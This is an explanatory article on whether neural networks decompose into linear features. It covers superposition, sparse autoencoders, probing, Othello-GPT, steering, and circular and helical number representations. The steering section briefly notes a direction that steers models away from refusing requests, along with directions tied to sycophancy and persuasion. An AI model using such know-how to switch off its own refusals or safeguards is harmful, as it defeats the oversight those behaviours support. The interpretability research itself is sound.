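# Do neural networks decompose into linear features, and what do such features explain?

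## What does it mean for a network to decompose into linear features?

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Training sets its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Nobody chooses them by hand, so a finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Interpretability researchers try to provide one. Much of their work is based on the idea that the network's activity between layers is a sum of separate ingredients, called features, each of which represents something such as a topic, a language or a piece on a game board. If this idea is right, one could hope to understand a network by listing its features and tracing what each of them does. Researchers disagree about how far it is right.

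### The equation and its three claims

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, for every token. We call this list the activation vector, a(x), where x is the input. Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. Four thousand numbers specify a point in a space we can't draw, but lengths and angles there follow the same formulas. A direction is an arrow in that space, with length 1 by convention.

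The dot product measures how much of a direction an activation vector contains. We compute it by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For the activation vector (3, 1, −2) and the direction (0.6, 0, −0.8), it is 1.8 + 0 + 1.6 = 3.4. Geometrically, 3.4 is the length of the activation vector's shadow on the line through the direction, so taking the dot product is also called projecting onto the direction. Two directions have a dot product of 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

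Researchers look for features as directions, which can involve many entries of the list at once, because looking at the entries one at a time works for some networks but often fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In some layers, the individual entries also have no special status. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that scrambling the coordinates of a set of word vectors with a linear transformation, then undoing the scrambling in the weights that follow, gives an identical model.

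The central equation is

a(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ(x) fᵢ

Here fᵢ is the direction for feature i, which is the same for every input, and cᵢ(x) is a number that measures how strongly feature i is present in input x. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". Features for tennis, each of the two players, championship matches, events in England and decisive victories would all be active, meaning that their strengths are above zero. Features for cats or algebraic geometry would have strength zero. The activation vector should equal the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength. In the paper's formal version, strengths are never negative and no input has more than a fixed number of active features.

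The word "linear" applies only to that last step, from features to activation vector. Detecting that a headline reports a decisive victory may take any amount of non-linear computation in earlier layers.

The equation is based on three claims. Some of them could be true without the others, though they are usually treated as one idea. One is that each feature is a single number, which would exclude a variable that needs two, such as a position on a circle.

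A dot product can also recover a linear feature's strength from the activation vector. A neuron in the next layer begins by taking a dot product, so it can use the feature in one step. The direction for reading a feature need not be the direction along which the network writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) illustrates this with features for "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on this example, let the cat direction be (1, 0) and the happy direction (0.6, 0.8). If both features are active at strength 1, projecting onto the cat direction gives 1.6, because the happy direction has a component of 0.6 along it. Reading with the vector (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1, since that vector is perpendicular to the happy direction. In general, the reading for one feature is its own strength plus a contribution, called interference, from every other active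 feature, in proportion to the overlap between the reading vector and that feature's direction.

The remaining claim, completeness, is that the features, each scaled by its own strength, add up to the whole activation vector without counting anything twice. This does not follow from the other two claims, because a network could use two overlapping sets of features that each account for the whole vector.

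### Where the idea came from

The idea of linear features grew out of work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that arithmetic on these vectors could track meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as though one fixed direction led from male to female. The method is less reliable than this famous example suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75 per cent accuracy on analogy tests of this kind but fell below 30 per cent on a larger benchmark. In 2016 Alain and Bengio studied the layers of deep networks by training linear classifiers on the activations of image models. They found that features such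 as the presence of a cat or dog became easier to extract in deeper layers.

*Toy Models of Superposition* combined these earlier observations in 2022 and popularised the name "linear representation hypothesis". Psychologists had used the phrase in 1976 for the idea that people hold numbers in mind along an imaginary line. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. The 2022 paper also offered an answer to an obvious problem. A layer with four thousand numbers has room for only four thousand directions at right angles to one another, but a language model seems to deal with far more concepts than that.

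### Superposition

The proposed answer is superposition, in which the network gives features overlapping directions. This works because few features are active at any one time. A simple example is a two-dimensional layer with three features, whose directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ are unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Any two of them have a dot product of −0.5, and the three sum to zero.

Suppose feature 1 is active at strength 1 and the others are off. The activation vector is then f₁, and projecting it onto the three directions gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The correct readings are 1, 0 and 0, so both inactive features show interference. Because the interference is negative, a threshold that replaces every negative reading with zero removes it completely. Neural networks routinely do this with an operation called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

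If features 1 and 2 are both active, the activation vector is f₁ + f₂, which equals −f₃, and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The threshold still sets feature 3 to zero, but features 1 and 2 read at half their true strength because each lowers the other's reading by 0.5. If all three features are active, their directions cancel and the activation vector is zero.

| Active features | Readings along f₁, f₂, f₃ | After the threshold | True strengths |
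|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

How well this works depends on how often features are active at the same time. If each of the three features is active half the time, independently of the others, then two or more are active on half of all inputs, which is too often for the scheme to work. If each is instead active on one input in a hundred, this happens on only about three inputs in ten thousand, and the layer can store three features in two dimensions with almost no loss. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning rarely active.

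Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn superposition in training. They passed five artificial features of differing importance through a two-dimensional layer and trained the network to reconstruct the original five numbers with a ReLU at the output. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity (each feature absent four times in five) it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90 per cent it kept all five, in a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are less than 90 degrees apart, so their interference is positive and a threshold at zero would not remove it. The network learned a slightly negative bias, which raises the threshold, and lengthened the directions to compensate. Without the ReLU, the same network gains nothing by storing more features than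 it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks.

Real layers have thousands of dimensions, and the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, compares this to compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero.

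In the wheel with three spokes, the true strengths can still be recovered when two features are active. Subtracting the smallest reading from all three and multiplying by two thirds gives exactly 1, 1 and 0. This recipe works whenever at most two features are active and none is negative, but it has to compare the readings with one another, which no single dot product can do. Storing features as a sum is therefore a weaker condition than being able to read them linearly. Garg and colleagues worked out how much weaker in terms of m, the number of features, and k, the largest number active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough, but if each feature has to be readable by a dot product, the number needed grows roughly with k². Doubling the number of active features then roughly quadruples the dimensions needed for linear reading,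 but only about doubles the number needed for flexible decoding. Adding a bias and an activation function to the reading does not help much.

The k² comes from guarding against the worst case, in which interference from all k active features adds up. Each overlap must then be smaller than the tolerable error divided by k, and random directions only get that close to perpendicular when there are around k² dimensions. Far fewer dimensions are needed if the interference partly cancels. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that a number of dimensions proportional to k log m is enough for linear reading to succeed with high probability on a given input. In both analyses, the required number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with m, so there is room for an enormous number of features. These results show what the geometry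 permits, but they don't establish what any particular network does with it.

### Finding candidate directions

If a network does store features in superposition, nobody knows the directions in advance. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network trained on the activation vectors of the first. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector a into a long list z of non-negative numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation â of the original:

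z = ReLU(E(a − b) + t)

â = Dz + b

E and D are matrices, and b and t are lists of constants, all of them learned. Each entry of z is a latent. A row of E is the vector for reading that latent, the matching entry of t sets its threshold, and the matching column of D is the direction it contributes to the sum. Training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

where the first term is the squared error of the reconstruction and the second is a penalty on the total activity of the latents. The constant λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The decoder is the central equation again, with an added constant and an approximate fit.

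Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of this kind on a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and between 512 and 131,072 latents. They chose a simple encoder partly because a more powerful algorithm might find features that the network itself can't access with its dot products and thresholds. They also let the encoder and decoder learn separate vectors for each latent, and the two vectors do differ. When the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replicated the work on another small model, the encoder and decoder vectors of a typical latent had a cosine similarity (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) of only about 0.5.

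A latent is only a candidate for a feature. Neither term in the loss refers to what the network does with the activation vector, so the autoencoder can learn a latent simply because it helps compress the data. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a model with three features for colour and three for shape. A large enough autoencoder might memorise the nine combinations and miss the six features. The penalty can even be lower when it does. If "red" and "circle" have perpendicular directions and both are active at strength 1, two separate latents have a total activation of 2, while a single "red circle" latent pointing along the diagonal reconstructs the same vector with an activation of about 1.41.

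Some latents seem to reflect nothing in the network. Bricken's team found a cluster of latents that each fired on about one token in ten million. Almost none of these latents were interpretable, and the team attributed them to the autoencoder's training. The method also produced latents when applied to a transformer with randomised weights, and many of these each responded to one particular token. The team took no position on whether networks are really made of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", but they leaned towards the first view because similar latents appeared in different models.

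### Weak and strong forms

Smith, who was then working on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguished two forms of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. He considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, since we can't infer much from confirmed examples about the features nobody has found. The difference matters for AI safety because one proposal is to check every feature of a model for danger, and a complete list of directions is a complete list of features only if the strong form holds.

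The weak form is also flawed, because almost nothing could refute it. Lee and colleagues observe that a defender can always say a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". They propose making the claim about one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named layer, on a stated set of inputs, and saying separately whether the feature is only readable there or whether the network also uses it. This gives up on a general law, but the uneven record of the word analogies suggests that no such law holds.

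Both forms are often paired with monosemanticity, the idea that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand in isolation, though neither form requires it. Smith gives a counterexample from programming. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a network could similarly keep a count for its own computation, stored as a single number along one direction. A dot product would read the count, and the count would contribute to the sum like any other feature, so the linear representation hypothesis would hold for it. Yet the counter would match no topic or word in the text, and only someone who already understood the procedure could tell what it was for. Researchers usually interpret a latent by collecting the passages on which it fires most strongly and looking for what they have in common. For a counter, those passages would probably seem unrelated, and the researcher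 might well discard a variable on which the whole computation depended.

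## Why expect linear features, and have any been found that the network uses?

Although no term in a network's training objective rewards it for storing features as directions, researchers expected to find such features, mainly because of how each layer takes in the output of the layers before it.

### What the architecture favours

A neuron begins by taking a dot product, so every neuron in the next layer can directly use a feature that lies along a direction, and each can combine a different selection of features. A feature stored in a more complicated form would need extra layers to unpack it. Lee and colleagues consider this explanation largely speculative and trace it to Henighan and Olah, who suggested in 2023 that networks may tend to store information in forms that take little computation to retrieve. It explains why linear storage is convenient, but a network with spare layers could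 still store features in a form that needs unpacking.

The design of the transformer, the type of network behind current chatbots, is a related reason to expect linear features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the transformer's activation vector as a running total. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token to another, and a block of neurons, which works on each token separately, and all of them add their output to the same vector. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless something later cancels it, so a neuron many layers later can still read it with a dot product. But the terms of this sum are the outputs of whole attention heads and neuron blocks, each a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. Whether those outputs are themselves sums of features is an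 empirical question.

For the last layer there is a proper derivation. A language model ends by taking the dot product of its final activation vector a(x) with a separate vector u for every token in its vocabulary. These dot products are the tokens' scores. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

P(y | x) = exp(a(x) · u_y) / Σ exp(a(x) · u_y′)

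Suppose the text so far is "He is the" and we want to compare "king" with "queen" as the next word. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = a(x) · (u_queen − u_king)

The right-hand side is a dot product with a fixed vector, so the log-odds of "queen" against "king" can be read linearly from the last layer, whatever weights the model has learned. For example, let a(x) be (2, 1), u_king be (1, 0) and u_queen be (0, 3). The scores are 2 for "king" and 3 for "queen". The dot product of a(x) with the difference vector (−1, 3) is −2 + 3 = 1, so "queen" is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as "king". The same vector can be used to change the log-odds. Adding a tenth of it to a(x) gives (1.9, 1.3), which raises the log-odds to 2 and makes "queen" about 7.4 times as likely as "king".

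Park and colleagues built on this derivation in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). According to Lee and colleagues, Park's team separated three meanings of "linear". A concept may count as linear because the differences between paired words, such as king and queen, all point the same way, because a dot product measures it, or because adding a vector changes it. Park's team proved that the three meanings agree under a suitable rule for measuring lengths and angles. Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Jiang and colleagues (2024) showed that this loss, combined with the softmax, promotes linear structure.

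The derivation guarantees a direction for each pair of tokens, but whether king–queen and man–woman share a direction depends on what the model has learned. Park's team found shared directions in Llama 2 7B for gender, plurals, translation and the link between a country and its capital, but not for the link between a part and its whole. They also reported that unrelated concepts had perpendicular directions. This is weak evidence because, as other researchers pointed out, even random concepts have nearly perpendicular directions in a space with so many dimensions.

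A larger problem is that both proofs need a softmax acting directly on the activation vector, which happens only at the last layer. Experiments find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues report that probes and interventions for sentiment and toxic language work best in the middle layers and get worse towards the end, while the accuracy of probes for places and dates levels off about halfway through. Experiments that found non-linear representations found them most often in the last layer, the opposite of what one would expect from the proofs. There is a proposed explanation, based on information theory and geometry, for why middle layers give better representations in general, but why they should be more linear is an open problem.

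### How much room linear reading takes

Reading features by dot products takes more dimensions than unrestricted decoding, and Garg and colleagues proved bounds on how many it needs. Suppose a layer stores a million features (m), of which at most ten (k) are active on any input. With natural logarithms and constants dropped, unrestricted decoding takes k log(m/k) dimensions, which is 10 × 11.5 = 115. Reading by dot products needs at least about (k² / log k) log(m/k) dimensions, or 500, and k² log m dimensions are enough, which is 100 × 13.8 = 1,380.

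| Active features out of a million | Any decoding method | Dot products, lower limit | Dot products, enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,380 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,440 | 5,530 |

These figures only show how the requirements compare, because they leave out constants that can be large. The proof that k² log m dimensions are enough uses random directions. If we keep its constants and let every reading be wrong by up to 0.5, ten active features out of a million need about 22,000 dimensions, so a layer with four thousand is much too small for the guarantee. But the guarantee covers every possible combination of ten features, and Vompa's result suggests that typical combinations need far fewer dimensions.

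The lower limit holds even when the vector for reading a feature differs from the direction along which the network writes it. The proof uses a table of the dot products between every reading vector and every writing direction. If reading were perfect, the table would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and even coming close to that pattern requires vectors with many dimensions. With too few dimensions, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes noticeably. A theorem about graphs then implies that at least 2k other features interfere with some single feature. At least k of them push its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates those k features together ruins the reading.

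A feature's reading and writing vectors can point in very different directions. Garg's team give a simple construction. Let c₁, c₂, p and q be mutually perpendicular unit vectors. Feature 1 has writing vector c₁ + 3p and reading vector c₁ + 3q, and feature 2 has the same vectors with c₂ in place of c₁. The reading vector for feature 1 has a dot product of 1 with its own writing vector and 0 with that of feature 2, so it reads feature 1 without interference from feature 2. But the two writing vectors are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.9, while each feature's reading and writing vectors are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.1. This can't happen if all the vectors have lengths close to 1. When lengths can vary, a small angle between two features' directions doesn't show that the features are related, and the vector that detects a feature may be the wrong one to add to change it.

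A feature can also be readable without the network using it. If the next layer has four thousand neurons, it computes only four thousand dot products, so it can't extract a million features separately. Garg's team conclude that layers must do more than pick out individual features.

### Readable and used

Lee and colleagues argue that research on linear features has often confused formation with use. A feature forms when it becomes linearly readable, and it is used when the rest of the network relies on it. They define a test for each, given a fixed model, location, feature f and dataset D.

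The feature is linearly represented at that location if some matrix W and list of constants b make the average loss small enough:

average over x in D of loss(W a(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here f(x) is the true value of the feature for input x, and ε is the tolerance. If the feature is a category, the loss can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and the formula then means that a linear probe's error rate is at most ε. To define use for a representation that passes this test, the researcher specifies an edit to the activation vector that should change the feature. The network uses the representation if the edit changes the network's output in the same way that a real change in the feature would.

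A probe alone can't establish that a network uses a property, because it may pick up traces that no later layer depends on. It may not even show much about whether the network formed the feature, because some of the probe's success may come from its own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 that researchers measure this by also training their probes on control tasks. Lee's definition doesn't include such a comparison, and it leaves the tolerance to the researcher, so someone who sets ε at 0.25 could call a feature linear when the probe barely beats guessing. A linear probe that fails doesn't show that the information is absent, either. White and colleagues (2021) recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately with a non-linear probe than with comparable linear ones in several languages, so the information was present in a form that the linear probes partly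 missed.

### Othello-GPT

The best-documented feature that passes both tests comes from a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and all trapped discs change colour. A single move can therefore change squares far from where the new disc lands.

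Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The network had eight layers and activation vectors of 512 numbers. Its input was a list of moves such as A4 or H6, with no information about the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, Li's team trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02 per cent.

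Li's team then tried to read the board from the activation vectors, using a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes were right at most 80 per cent of the time, not much better than the 71 to 73 per cent they scored on an untrained network. Non-linear probes, small networks with one hidden layer, reached 98 per cent. Li's team concluded that the representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way", which would have made it a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis.

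*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) overturned this conclusion by changing the labels. Its linear probes classified each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, lowest to highest layer score |
|---|---|---|
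| Linear | black, white, empty | 62–75% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63–99% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 91–99.6% |

The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 per cent accuracy by the middle of the network, compared with 62 per cent for always guessing the most common state of each square at each stage of the game. It was also more accurate than the non-linear probe for colours at every layer.

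A short calculation explains why linear probes work for "mine" and "yours" but not for "black" and "white". Let s be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc is black when s and t have the same sign, so its colour is the product s × t. If the network stores s and t along two directions, the black cases are at two opposite corners of a square and the white cases are at the other two. No straight line separates them, but a non-linear probe can compute the product. On black's turns alone, "mine" and "black" mean the same thing, so a linear probe for "black" would work as well as one for "mine". The same layer of the same network therefore represents disc colour linearly on one dataset but not on another, which is a good reason to include the dataset in the definition.

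High accuracy in the early layers is weak evidence that the network tracks the full state of the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" succeeds even on an Othello network with a single layer. If a disc hasn't been captured, it still belongs to the player who placed it, and whether the move came at an odd or even point in the list is enough to identify that player.

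To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, both teams took a position from a game, edited the activation vectors to change one square, and checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing. Li's team edited by gradient descent, adjusting the activation vector in small steps until the non-linear probe's output matched the new board. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network's predictions didn't simply come from similar positions in its training data.

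Nanda and colleagues used addition instead. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction to the activation vector at each layer, and errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, and errors fell from 2.73 to 0.02. The edit had to cover enough layers, probably because information from earlier layers stays in the running total, or because later layers undo the change. Since the probe's reading vectors also worked for writing, the reading and writing directions can't be as far apart in this network as Garg's construction allows.

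Nanda's team also traced how one of these features forms. Once someone plays on a square, it is never empty again, so the network only has to pass on which moves have already occurred. They calculated from the weights what each attention head in the first layer adds when it attends to a given move. Averaged over the 60 playable squares, the best-matching head's contribution had a cosine of −0.86 with the "empty" direction, which means it points nearly the opposite way. The probe for empty squares is 77 per cent accurate just before these heads and 99 per cent accurate just after them. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which also supports the choice of labels.

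The probes also found an unexpected feature that marks the discs captured on the current move. Subtracting its direction reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but less complete than that of the board edits. A program that updated the board after every move would need such a feature, but a network with eight layers can't make up to 60 updates in sequence. Nanda's team saw the feature as a hint about a part of the computation they hadn't worked out.

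Even this network may not always work out the legal moves from its full representation of the board. If it did, it should get the board right at an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about the thirtieth move of the game onwards, it often gets the legal moves right first. Nanda's team found the same pattern when they required only 90 per cent of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make each move legal. Editing the board representation still worked late in the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The team suggested that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, some of which may not need the full board. An intervention can therefore show that a network uses a feature without showing that it always depends on that feature.

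Nanda's team themselves raised a version of the worry that a researcher could rescue the hypothesis from any failure by relabelling. If a neuron held the square of the distance between two objects, one could call this a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared, and squared distance is the natural quantity for calculating gravity. In Othello-GPT, the new labels improved a probe's score, but they also led to successful edits by simple addition and fitted the alternating pattern of the attention heads, which played no part in training the probes. A relabelling without such further results would deserve much less credit.

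### Steering language models

Most evidence that language models use linear features comes from steering, which means adding a direction to the activation vectors while the model generates text. In a well-known case from 2024, raising the activation of a sparse autoencoder latent for the Golden Gate Bridge drew the answers of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet towards the bridge. Lee and colleagues also describe broader work from 2025. Kim and colleagues found directions for liberal and conservative perspectives in Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna models with about seven billion weights each, and both probes and interventions worked best in the middle layers. Agarwal and colleagues studied hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness. In a 28-layer model, probing and steering were both most effective at layer 15.

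These results are harder to interpret than the ones from Othello. The rules of Othello determine exactly which moves should become legal when a disc changes sides, so a successful edit has passed a strict test. No comparable rules determine what a model should write when it is made slightly more pessimistic. Checking whether the text has generally become more pessimistic is a much looser test, and several different directions might pass it. The effect of a steering vector can also vary from one input to the next.

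Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues warn that the model may represent refusal in a complicated way across many layers and components, and that a direction which changes the behaviour need not be the only or complete representation of refusal. This may not matter much to someone who wants to control refusals, but it matters a great deal for the claim that the model's concept of refusal is a direction. The other steering results also show that these directions affect behaviour without showing that they capture the whole feature.

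### Where linear structure is missing

The fall in GloVe's accuracy when researchers moved from one set of word analogies to a larger one was an early sign that linear structure is patchy. Merullo and colleagues have since found a pattern in where it appears, in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). As Lee and colleagues describe the work, it looked at facts that link a subject to an object, such as France to Paris, in the language models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. For each type of fact, the test was whether a single matrix W and vector b could turn the activation vector for the subject, taken from a middle layer, into the one for the object at the last layer:

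a_object ≈ W a_subject + b

A linear map from subject to object works for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives, although Hernandez and colleagues (2024) had found that models learn both kinds of fact well. Merullo's team found that the linear map tends to appear when the subject and object often occur together in the training data, and is usually missing otherwise.

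The formula is more general than the word analogies. Adding one fixed vector to get from "king" to "queen" is the special case in which W leaves its input unchanged, so if no matrix works, no fixed vector will either. But the test covers only the step from subject to object. The name of a chief executive might still be linearly readable at a later layer, after the network has looked it up by non-linear means. The result shows that a model can learn a relation without giving it a linear form, but the answer itself may still have a direction.

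The cause of the pattern is also unclear. Frequent pairs might lead training towards a linear map, or some other property of common facts might be responsible. Lee's team list this as an open problem. If frequency is the cause, linear tools would be less suited to finding rare or unusual knowledge, because linear structure would be least likely to exist there.

### Why examples can't establish the strong form

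Barez and colleagues take the success of probes, steering and sparse autoencoders as support for the weak form, and treat the linear representation hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. In principle, a large enough sample could also support the strong form, provided that it claims only that the vast majority of features are linear. If 300 features drawn at random from a network were all linear, we could be about 95 per cent confident that no more than 1 per cent of the network's features were nonlinear. In a network with a million features, up to 10,000 could still be nonlinear.

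Nobody can draw a sample from all of a network's features, because nobody has a list of them. Researchers study features they have thought of and can label, such as sentiment or the owner of a disc, or features found by a sparse autoencoder, which are linear by construction. Lee and colleagues found that a substantial part of the literature assumes linearity in order to justify its methods. A study that doesn't try a non-linear alternative can't find that it fits better. Statistical tests don't remove the problem. Guo and colleagues (2025) showed that attributes such as gender, age and occupation line up with directions better than randomly shuffled labels do, but this doesn't show that directions are the best description of those attributes.

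Evidence that one feature is linear is also little evidence that another is, even when they have the same name. Park's team studied gender through pairs such as king and queen, while the work on Claude 3 Sonnet looked at gender bias in sentences about nurses, so a linear result for one doesn't show that the other is linear. Features also need to be tested again in each new model, because different data or a different architecture may produce a different arrangement.

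A linear probe can score perfectly even when the representation it reads isn't a single direction. At least two language models arrange the days of the week around a circle. A straight line through such a circle can separate Saturday and Sunday from the other five days, so a probe for "weekend" would be right every time, but its score wouldn't reveal that the days lie on a circle.

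## Which representations are not single directions?

Several representations don't fit the idea of one direction per feature. Some language models arrange the weekdays in a circle and numbers on a helix, and some small recurrent networks use a vector's length to record something that its direction doesn't. Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis have replies to these cases, but how well a reply works depends on which part of the hypothesis the case contradicts.

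### Days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for features that take more than one number to describe. Each latent in a sparse autoencoder has only one direction, so an autoencoder should cover a circle with a group of latents that point in similar directions. The team therefore grouped similar latents, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and looked at the shapes the resulting points formed. They found circles for the days of the week and the months in both models, and for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

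On an idealised circle, neighbouring days are 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees apart. If Monday is day 0, the coordinates of day n are the cosine and sine of n × 360/7 degrees.

| Day | Angle | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154.3° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 205.7° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
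| Saturday | 257.1° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

Adding days then becomes rotation. Friday is at 205.7 degrees, and four days are worth another 205.7. The total is 411.4 degrees, or 51.4 after a full turn, so four days after Friday is Tuesday. A line numbered from 0 to 6 would need a special rule for getting from Sunday to Monday, but a circle doesn't. In coordinates, rotating a day at angle A by an angle B gives

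cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Both formulas multiply a number that depends on the day by a number that depends on the interval, so a network that used them couldn't find the answer just by adding a vector for the interval to a vector for the day.

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels' team asked them questions such as which day is two days from Monday, and similar questions about months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions. Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10, about what guessing would achieve, so a network can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

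For Mistral and Llama, researchers trained a probe that maps the activation vector at the day's token onto a circle. They then moved the point to another day's position and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the answer for the new day almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation vector did. Later layers evidently use the information about the day in this plane, but the experiment doesn't show that they add days by rotating the circle.

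### Numbers on a helix

The evidence for rotation is stronger in ordinary addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modelled the activation vector for a number *a* as a matrix multiplied by a list of nine values: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of *a* × 360/T degrees for T equal to 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call the combination of a line and four circles a generalised helix.

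In the sum 37 + 25, 37 is at 252 degrees on the circle with period 10, and 25 is at 180. These angles add up to 432 degrees, or 72 after a full turn, which is the position of every number ending in 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 133.2 and 90 degrees, and their total of 223.2 is the position of 62. The circle with period 100 would be enough if the network could read angles perfectly, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so the circles with shorter periods help to separate them.

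To test whether the models use this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activation vector with the helix's estimate of the vector for the right number. This raised the score of the correct answer by up to 7.21. Inserting the true activation vector raised it by 8.34, and an approximation built from the nine directions of greatest variation raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the nine directions on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0, so it probably isn't the whole representation of number.

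Weekday and month questions also depend on these number circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) followed the calculation through Llama 3.1 8B. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. The two inputs come together in layer 18, at the last token of the question. A calendar circle is present at the month token, but at the last token the researchers couldn't reliably find one until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

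They confirmed this by copying part of the activation vector from one prompt to another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February about as often as it answers month questions correctly on its own. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt made it answer 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month. For some questions that the model had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied sum was correct (30) in 63 per cent of the interventions, so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

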